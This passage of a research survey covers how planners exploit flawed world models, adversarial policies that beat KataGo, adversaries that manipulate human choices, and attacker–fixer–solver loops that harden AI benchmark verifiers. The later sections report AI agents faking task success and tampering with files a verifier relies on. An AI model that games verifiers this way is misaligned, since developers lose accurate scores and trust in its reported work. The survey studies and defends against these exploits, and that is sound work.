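Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't require a correct model, so it holds unchanged even when the class of agent models is poor. The regret bound and the bound on accumulated error in Dann and colleagues' paper also hold unchanged. The convergence theorem still holds if its other conditions are met, but the players may converge to a simulator with large errors.

What remains of these guarantees may be too weak to use. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, H is 9,900 times the range of possible monthly costs. Even with ideal exploration data, an average error of 0.001 in the predicted probabilities allows an extra cost of about a tenth of the largest possible difference in long-run cost between two policies. Few agent models are likely to predict people that accurately. The loop may do much better in practice, because the bound describes the worst case and the helicopter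 flew well with models that were plainly wrong.

Both methods also leave the choice of model class to people. The pooled data can show the tax analysts that a straight line fits poorly, but an analyst still has to think of trying a line that bends.

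## Learned world models: when exploits must exist and how to recognize one

After an analyst repairs an error, the model will still be wrong somewhere. How far the repair loop can go depends on whether enough repairs could remove every exploit, and whether anyone can tell an exploit from a good policy before trying it. Much of the recent work on both questions concerns *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a robot or its surroundings will do next. A planner exploits errors in a world model in the same way as errors in an agent model.

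### Policies ranked in the wrong order

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation as a ranking error. In the earlier notation, where S(p) is the real score of a policy and e(p) its value gap, two policies p and q form an inversion if

S(p) > S(q), but S(p) + e(p) < S(q) + e(q).

A model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains at least one inversion.

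The straight line in the tax example predicts revenue of 0.455 at a 70% tax and 0.320 at 40%. The 70% tax really raises only 0.280, less than the 40% tax, so the pair is an inversion. If the government can choose only among 10%, 30% and 70%, the line still overestimates revenue at 70% by 0.175, but it is safe because it ranks the three rates in their true order, with 70% best and 10% worst. The definition also counts errors that make a good policy look bad.

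Inversions occur in practice. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot policies in nine settings, on a real robot and in simulation. The simulation ranked them correctly in eight. In the ninth, one policy succeeded more often than the other on the real robot (40% vs. 35% of trials) but less often in simulation (37.5% vs. 73.75%).

A small error in a model can reverse the ranking of two policies whose true values differ widely. To illustrate a two-state system from Bhamidipaty and colleagues' proofs, suppose a shop earns 1 a month until its customers leave for good, and each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Steady prices never drive customers away, while frequent price changes have a 10% chance each month of driving them all away. Steady prices are therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and frequent changes are worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26.

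Now suppose a model swaps the two risks. None of its monthly probabilities is off by more than 10 percentage points, but a shop that follows the planner loses almost half of what it could have earned.

### Which sets of policies can be made safe

The main theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, where a policy sets the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the planner's options include some policy and every small adjustment of its probabilities. Then an inversion exists unless the model ranks all the options in their true order, or all of them score the same in the model or in reality. Outside these cases, a model that rates two of the options as equal when one is better must also reverse the order of some other pair.

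The proof compares the direction of adjustment that raises a policy's real score fastest with the direction that raises its simulated score fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, some small step from it raises one score and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that step form an inversion. If the directions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere, because both scores are ratios of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and the model therefore ranks every policy correctly.

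Restricting the planner to near-optimal policies doesn't rule out exploits, since that set also contains small adjustments. If every policy in the set really is within ε of the best, choosing the wrong one lowers the return by at most ε. But the planner can only identify policies that are near-optimal in the model, and those can be terrible in reality.

On a rich set of policies, then, repairs can't remove every inversion without getting the whole ranking right. They can make the inversions smaller. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that reality and the model can't both favour opposite policies by more than

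h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For the shop, h is 10 and δ is 0.1, so the limit is 4.74. The shop's inversion is exactly that size, so no general limit could be tighter.

To rule out inversions larger than a tenth of the highest possible score, δ must be very small, at most about 0.012 when h is 10 and about 0.0011 when h is 100. The requirement for h = 100 is roughly as strict as Ross and Bagnell's bound. δ must be this small in every state, including those that nobody has observed. Typical inversions may be much smaller than the theoretical limit on their size. In two exploitable examples that Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, against limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

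The other way to make a planner safer is to give it fewer options. The theorem doesn't apply to a short list of policies, or to policies set by a single number, such as a tax rate. Such sets may be safe or unsafe, depending on the model. For errors in a reward function, an earlier theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues guarantees that for almost any finite set of policies, some imperfect reward function can safely replace the true one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that this guarantee fails for models. In their counterexample, however, every possible model ranks the three policies correctly, though they present the result as bad news. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either and the third is in between, so no error about what happens next can change the order. Nobody yet knows a general rule for which sets of policies are safe.

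An experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze supports the use of menus. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had one world model rank eight plans at a time, then executed all eight from the same starting point. They did this in 300 situations with plans from three sources.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | Model picks the best of eight | Real error of the model's pick |
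|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| A network trained on recordings to aim for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |
| Long search against the model | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model was useless for choosing among the results of long searches. The search had already given all of those plans excellent predicted scores, and the remaining differences were mostly error. The model ranked the recorded plans most accurately, but choosing among them gave the worst results, because those plans weren't directed at the goal and so lacked good options.

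### Searching longer and doing worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests how often a planner finds a working plan and then replaces it with an exploit. The main planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), tries 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. Researchers normally execute only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every iteration, in the physics program that the world model imitates, to check whether it worked.

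In the Wall task, the planner has to steer through a door between two rooms. Its plan worked on 56% of problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60. The predicted results kept improving over the 30 iterations.

The *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that the planner solves at some iteration but fails with its final plan. Tian and colleagues measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI, averages the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes.

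| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWM, Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 47% | – |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube (moving a cube) | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM, PushT (pushing a block) | 8% | – |
| LeWM, TwoRoom (another door task) | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | – |

Exploits are therefore common in some settings and absent in others, even with the same world model. A low exploit rate doesn't mean that the planner does well, since the rate excludes problems the planner never solves.

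Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with a working one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the model gave the failing plan a better score every time. The predicted score separated failing plans from working ones barely better than chance, and so did the distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training data. The model predicted that the failing plans would end in ordinary states. Unusually large actions were a slightly better sign of failure on Wall but almost useless on Cube, where the exploits combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted.

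### Reading the actions back

A plan can still contradict its own predicted results. Tian and colleagues' *round-trip check* looks for this:

1. The world model predicts the states that the planned actions will produce.
2. A second, small network, trained on the recordings, infers from each pair of consecutive states what action led from one to the other.
3. The planner adds any mismatch between the inferred and planned actions to the plan's cost.

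These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place. For example, one step left and two steps right end where a single step right would. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five actions, which can be inferred from the states before and after them.

On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 39% to 76% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. Where the adversarial rate was already low, the check brought no significant gain, and success on one task fell from 67% to 52%. It therefore makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before adding the check.

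The check changes how the planner scores plans but does not correct the world model. On Wall, Tian and colleagues also traced the exploits to their cause, as the repair loop would require. In the training data, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the position labels. The model had learned both and underestimated how far actions would move the agent, although its prediction error on held-out data had looked normal. As a result, the plans used actions that were too large.

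Briefly retraining the model on corrected labels raised CEM's success to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The same retraining on the original labels barely helped, which shows that the improvement came mainly from correcting the labels. This is an unusually clear example of the full loop of exploit, diagnosis, repair and new search. But the reported search of the corrected model used only CEM, so it doesn't show whether MPPI, which had the higher adversarial rate, could still find exploits.

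Some plans fail because the planner's search missed a better plan, not because they exploit the model. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by scoring a plan that is known to work with the planner's own model. If it scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it. This explained 19 of 25 failures in the paper's version of Wall. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known plan never scored better than the planner's best candidate, so more searching would have been the wrong remedy. The two results on Wall don't necessarily conflict, because a model can rate an exploit above one working plan and below another.

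### A robot whose data contained no falls

A learned simulator can also fail because its training data leave out a kind of event. The Robotic World Model is a published neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times a second. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt it and trained new versions on the 200 seconds of simulated walking data its developers had released. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings well.

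Singh then trained a walking policy in each of three of the rebuilt simulators and tested the policies in a separate physics model. All three fell in every test episode, even though their average simulated scores were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator had a lower average simulated score, 2.07, but fell in only 10% of episodes.

The robot never falls in the released data, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. At most 0.2% of their simulated episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to real falls, they predicted at most 12% of those falls. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own walking policy. Distance from the data was a useful sign here, although it had failed in Tian and colleagues'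 work, where exploits led to predicted states that looked ordinary.

The natural repair is to collect data that include failures. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model, a quarter of them from policies trained in earlier simulators, and trained a new simulator from scratch. Policies trained in it didn't walk either. One learned to end each episode after a single step, because the simulator applied a penalty whenever its five internal predictors gave different outputs, and the penalty outweighed the reward for walking. Singh later found that the new simulator had used the wrong scaling and too little training, so this result is weak evidence against broader data.

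A second attempt started from the developers' simulator and retrained it slightly on data from the physics model. All 18 retrained copies that Singh tested predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Twenty small updates were enough to cause this. A repair can therefore improve a model's fit to the data and still make it worse for the planner. A team that checked only short-range prediction error would have approved all 18 copies.

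Running a trusted policy inside each copy did identify the good ones. Singh ran the developers' walking policy in the 18 copies and the original, and measured how well it followed its commands. This ranked the simulators in nearly the same order as the performance of the policies later trained in them, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But all 18 copies came from the same original, so the test may only have measured how far each had drifted from it. Singh, who worked alone and without a real robot, treats the result as secondary.

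### Checks for simulated people

A government can't enact a new tax policy after every iteration of its planner, but the test is feasible in games like the investment game, where groups of people could play under several intermediate versions of a rule. If people did better under an earlier version than under the final one, that would show how long the planner can search before it begins to exploit the simulated players. For larger policies, analysts can only run the test against a more detailed simulator that they trust, and that simulator may share the same false assumptions.

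The round-trip check needs no trials, but it catches only models that contradict the records. In the tax example, the line predicts that people work half of full time at a 100% tax. An analyst who fits a reverse line to the same records, to infer the tax from hours worked, will infer a 100% tax from those hours. This matches the planned tax, so the exploit passes the check. Measuring the plan's distance from the data does flag it, since 100% is far above the highest recorded rate of 40%, but the same measure would also flag a good policy that nobody has tried.

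Running a trusted policy carries over best, because governments and companies have records of what past policies did. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares how simulated shoppers respond to two recommendation systems with the results of a controlled test on real shoppers. A simulator that fails such a test needs repair, but one that passes may still be exploitable. The tax line, for example, predicts revenue at a 40% tax perfectly and is still exploitable. Jia and colleagues' test has a similar limit here. If a past policy scores better than the planner's choice, the search was poor, but if the planner's choice scores better, it could be an exploit or a real improvement.

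Realism alone is as poor a guide for simulated people as it was for simulated traders. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used language models to simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. Across countries, the accuracy of the simulated answers correlated at only 0.10 with the accuracy of the messages' estimated effects. Choosing the prompt that gave the most accurate individual answers increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases.

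A correct prediction of a past effect can be weak evidence for a model if the effect was small. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. The predictions matched the human results within a set margin in 58 cases, but in 42 of these, a prediction of no effect would also have matched. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 captured something about the interventions' effects, since a simulation that ignored the interventions would have produced fewer than two such matches. Past policies that clearly changed what people did are therefore the most useful for testing an agent model.

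## Go programs: retraining an agent against opponents that beat it

Comparing a simulation with past policies can't show how it will fare against a planner that trains on it after a repair. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in the board game Go, by repeatedly repairing a program called KataGo and training new opponents against the repaired versions. KataGo takes the place of the agent model, and its opponent that of the planner. An exploit is a strategy that beats KataGo but would lose to an ordinary human player.

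### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 × 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimated chance of winning. A search then explores likely continuations one step at a time. Each step is a *visit*, and more visits make KataGo stronger but slower. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which trained the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

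### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, using a modified version of KataGo's own training method. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search as it won more often.

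The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It secured one corner of the board and left stones scattered through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary also passed to end the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, an area containing enemy stones doesn't count as territory, so the adversary won.

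Wang and colleagues applied a narrow patch that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The original adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a more serious weakness.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which even amateurs can see. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

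This adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at 10 million visits. Searching that much can take more than an hour per move, so extra search isn't a practical repair. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's training used.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that the strategy won 14 of 15 games against a top bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

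### Three defences, three new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of self-play games from hand-made positions with such rings. By May 2023, a retrained KataGo using only 32 visits won all 50 test games against the old adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated between retraining KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

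| Defended program | Old adversary's wins | New adversary's wins | New adversary's computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
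| Transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The old adversary in the first and last rows is the original one that builds rings. In the second row, the old adversary is the new one from the first row, and in the third, it is the adversary from the eighth round. The computation includes training any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last figure is high mainly because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the original adversary to beat it took 409 GPU-days.

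The December 2023 version had a second weakness, unrelated to rings. An adversary trained from a different starting point got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 this one's win rate had fallen to zero and the other's had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an earlier adversary using only 293 GPU-days, and the adapted version won with a larger ring.

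The transformer tested whether convolution caused the weakness. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe. A comment in *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, describes a simple version that passes counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. This method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, but on a ring it could count the same points repeatedly. If convolution were the cause, a transformer should have been safe, but it also lost to rings, so replacing the convolutional network addressed the wrong cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how rings fail.

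### Nine rounds of repair

The repeated retraining comes closest to the full repair loop. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the retrained KataGo, usually raising KataGo's visits as the adversary improved.

| Round | GPU-days to repair KataGo | GPU-days to train the next adversary | Most visits KataGo used in that adversary's training |
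|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Repairs took little computation because the network only needed more games against an existing adversary. Finding the next adversary took 18 times as much computation overall. Checking the exploits required no extra work because the rules of Go determine the winner of every game.

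From the fifth round to the eighth, the adversaries never got beyond 64 visits in training, and three of the four did poorly against KataGo with even modest search. The ninth adversary, after longer training, beat every earlier version of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries' poor results did not mean that few exploits remained. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining poor strategies. A planner may stop finding exploits while some remain, so it is worth training it again from another starting point or for longer before declaring the model repaired.

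### How far the repairs overfitted

With at least 16 visits, each repaired KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The new adversaries still won with rings, changing mainly the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. A person would see these as the same trick, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. Retraining worked much like a series of point patches, although KataGo's network could in principle have learned the general lesson from so many examples.

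Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries outside the loop, which never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from the original adversary and the other from an early copy of it that hadn't yet learned to build rings. Both ultimately built rings, and they beat the final program in 91% and 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits they won only 5% and 4%, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired KataGo. The repairs therefore gave some protection against such adversaries, at least when KataGo searched deeply.

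The repairs also made KataGo somewhat weaker in normal play. At 4,096 visits, the original program won 66% of games against the final repaired one, although both were far stronger than any human. In preliminary tests, giving the adversary's games a much larger share of the training data often weakened KataGo's normal play considerably.

This is strong evidence that repairs can overfit to the strategies that prompted them. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of planner, because every adversary used the same training method and a similar small network. The final KataGo also still lost to the loop's own ninth adversary, so the experiment can't show what other planners would find against an agent that had stopped losing to the loop's adversaries.

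The nine rounds also don't show that the loop would never end. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, which would require a more efficient way to find them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent fails, without training a new adversary. A program could also be trained against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Neither approach appears to have produced a version of KataGo that withstands newly trained adversaries.

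Studies of other games suggest the same thing. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs for a digital card game were closely matched when they played each other, but their results differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to beat them. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so part of the difference could be luck. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary took away some of a program's available moves in small poker games and other settings, and more training didn't help the programs recover. But that adversary changes the game, so the result is weaker evidence about exploits that use only legal moves.

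### Real people have exploits too

In Go, stopping an exploit is always an improvement if KataGo plays as well as before against everyone else, because a perfect Go program would have no weaknesses for an adversary to use. A perfect agent model, however, would have the same weaknesses as the people it simulates, so removing one that those people have would make the model less accurate.

Those weaknesses can be large. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained small neural networks to imitate people in three tasks, then trained adversaries to manipulate the networks. In one task, a person repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. It learned to put rewards on the other square mostly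 when the person was unlikely to choose it, and so unlikely to see them.

The simulated people chose the adversary's preferred square 76.4% of the time. When 157 real people faced the same adversary, they chose it 70% of the time, a value gap of 6.4 percentage points. Equal rewards might suggest a rate of 50%, so about three-quarters of the adversary's apparent influence carried over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test.

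If someone repaired these simulated people as Tseng and colleagues repaired KataGo, by training them until no adversary could influence them, they could learn to ignore rewards and choose at random. Every adversary would then score 50% on average. The simulation would predict no manipulation, but adversaries push real people to 70%, so the error would grow from 6.4 points to 20 in the opposite direction. A regulator who used the simulation to check a sales tactic would approve one that works very well on real customers.

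The other two tasks also exposed weaknesses in people. In a test of attention, participants had to press a key for every shape except a rare one. They averaged 11.7 mistakes when an adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared, and 9.5 when the order was random. In a trust game, a person could invest money with the adversary, which received triple the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it and returned nothing in the last round. Simulated investors who never fell for this would poorly represent the people who did. Coletta and colleagues' idea of training simulated traders to keep an outside trader's profits low could make them unrealistic in the same way, because some real traders lose money to better ones.

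A safer target is the behaviour of people who have faced the same adversary. In the task with two squares, that would mean retraining the networks on the choices of the 157 participants, which should bring the simulated figure down towards 70% but not to 50%. The repair should also preserve people's particular weaknesses, because two agent models can be about equally easy to manipulate and still have different weaknesses. An adversary built to manipulate a standard learning algorithm pushed that algorithm to 73.4%, but pushed the networks that imitated people to only 58.1%.

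*Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of these adversaries, may help show what needs repair. It fitted networks to people's choices, and each network had only four internal units, few enough to examine how each kind of input affected behaviour. In the task with two squares, the adversary significantly changed only the networks' responses to unrewarded choices. A modeller could start by checking those responses against data from people.

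Simulated people can also be too easy to manipulate. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports on an experiment in which language models chose between baskets of hidden prizes and had to pay to look inside. The researchers nudged the models by making one option the default, suggesting it or highlighting it. A planner that tests policies on language models, as in *LLM Economist*, could therefore overestimate the effect of a well-chosen default. Making those models harder to influence would improve them only until they were as hard to influence as people.

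Dezfouli and colleagues propose a repair loop much like the one in the investment game. They conjecture that it "will often converge", but they didn't run it. KataGo's nine rounds suggest caution, because retraining on one version of a trick left the program vulnerable to the next. With people as the reference, every new version would also need new participants, and some might start to recognize the trick.

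## Automated repair of AI test environments and the cost of the next bug

Recruiting people for every round makes a repair loop slow and expensive. AI test environments contain no simulated people, and language models can do nearly all the work of repairing them, so researchers have run repair loops on hundreds of tasks and measured them more closely than any loop with simulated people. Each environment gives an AI agent a task on a computer, such as fixing a program or configuring a server. A program called a *verifier* then checks whether the agent has done the task, typically by running tests on the result and giving it a score.

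A verifier can fail in the same way as an agent model. Its author wants it to reward agents that do the task, but it can only check for certain signs of success, and an agent may find a way to produce those signs without doing the work. The verifier therefore corresponds to the agent model, and the agent corresponds to the planner. An exploit is a pass that the agent didn't earn, and the reference is the written task, as a person or another language model reads it. Developers use the scores to compare and train models, so an exploit can make a model look better than it is or teach it to cheat.

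### How many verifiers can an agent fool?

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five collections. The models saw the task but not the verifier's code. A language model then reviewed the 4,848 passing attempts and classed three-quarters of them as cheating. By this count, 323 tasks (16%) had a verifier that at least one model could fool. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

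*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same people, gives a higher figure of 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference seems to come from how the researchers matched attacks to tasks. The difference matters most for Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used collection of 89 tasks, where the number of exploitable tasks rose from 13 to 47. Neither paper's figures include exploits that all three models missed.

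Many tasks had several exploits. In one task, agents found three unrelated ways to fake setting up a virtual display, so blocking one would have left the other two.

### Attacker, fixer and solver

Zhong and colleagues built a loop in which language models play three roles:

1. The attacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. Later attempts can draw on summaries of the failed ones.
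2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the verifier to reject it. It can also rule that the attack was a legitimate solution after all.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.
4. The loop returns to step 1, and ends when all three attacks in a round fail or after ten rounds of attack and repair.

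The solver provides an honest attempt to check the verifier against. Without one, a fixer could get a perfect record by making the verifier reject everything, since nobody could fool it.

Two additions help the loop find more exploits. The attacker can read the verifier's code, although the agents that the verifier will later evaluate cannot. This access is meant to help a weak model find the weaknesses that a stronger model might find without it. Fixers on different tasks also share their repairs through a common pool.

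The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, as both the attacker and the fixer. For the final tests, they used two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, without showing them the verifier.

### KernelBench, round by round

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Its verifier checks that a program gives the right output and measures how quickly it runs. All 100 tasks used the same kind of verifier, so Zhong and colleagues tested the repairs on only one task. They collected 133 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from descriptions of publicly reported exploits, 49 that it devised without such descriptions, and 49 honest solutions. They then scored all of these programs with successive versions of the verifier.

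| Round | Attacks using reported exploits that worked | Unaided attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The relapse at round 5 appears because the researchers relaxed two over-strict defences after the run, and the table reports results for the relaxed verifiers. The verifier that the loop produced at round 5 let through only 5% of Gemini's attacks using reported exploits and none of its unaided ones, but it also rejected every honest solution. Much of its protection against Gemini came from the defences that blocked honest solutions too, so relaxing them let attacks succeed again. By round 8, the other defences were strong enough to stop the attacks by themselves. Claude Opus 4.7's unaided attacks showed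 no relapse, since 2% of them worked at round 5 with or without the strict defences.

During the run of about 24 hours, fixers working on 45 of the 100 tasks added 171 changes to the shared pool. The final verifier for the tested task contained 15 of these changes, all from 13 other tasks. Zhong and colleagues put the cost of using the models at about $5,000 for the whole project, including the tests.

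The 0% result comes from a fixed set of attacks. This is a fair test for attackers who never see the verifier or its verdicts, because they would submit the same programs whatever the verifier contained, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the repairs. The loop's own attacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended, so the loop had not converged even though it had dealt with every exploit in the test set.

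### A solver that was too easy to satisfy

The two over-strict defences got into the verifier because the researchers, to save computation on KernelBench, replaced the solver with each task's reference solution, a known correct program. The reference solutions never use the standard method for loading custom graphics code, which the task instructions show to agents. One of the fixers' defences disabled that method along with the exploits. The reference solutions still passed, so the loop kept the defence, and the final verifier rejected every honest solution from either model in the test.

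The loop briefly corrected itself in round 11, when a fixer copying repairs from the pool also wrote its own small honest solution, saw it fail and narrowed the defence. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and 22% of Claude's. But other tasks still had the broad version, and the fixer copied it back from the pool in the next two rounds, so sharing repairs evidently spreads bad ones as well as good ones.

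After the run, Zhong and colleagues exposed the problem with a single honest solution of a kind the loop had never tried. The verifier rejected it, so they showed it to the fixer and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed both defences. Acceptance rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and the test attacks still all failed.

On Terminal Bench, where the tasks are more varied, a language model was the solver throughout. The results on 77 tasks were weaker. The success rate fell from 39% to 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attacks and from 50% to 39% for attacks using reported exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

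A proper solver reduces over-strict repairs but doesn't eliminate them, because a single pass shows only that at least one honest solution still works. In one task, the agent has to debug a statistical program. The fixer added a test that compares the program's intermediate calculations with those of a reference version. This stopped agents from faking success, but it also failed agents that had fixed the program in another reasonable way.

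A few tasks can't be repaired by editing the verifier. In one, the agent must erase a file so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, this looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no check there could confirm that the agent had done it.

### Two later studies of verifier repair

In the original environments, the agent could tamper with files and tools that the verifier later used, so Zeng and colleagues first moved the verifier into a separate environment and copied over only the agent's listed output files. Then they ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in the weaker model's role. Each repair had to pass a review of the edit, a replay of known honest solutions and a fresh attempt by a solver.

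They also ran a much harder test than the earlier study did, letting the final attacker read the repaired verifier's code. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as a percentage of attempts.

| Stage | Unaided attacks | Attacks using reported exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
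| After separation | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Round 2 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Round 5 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Round 10 | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Round 15 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

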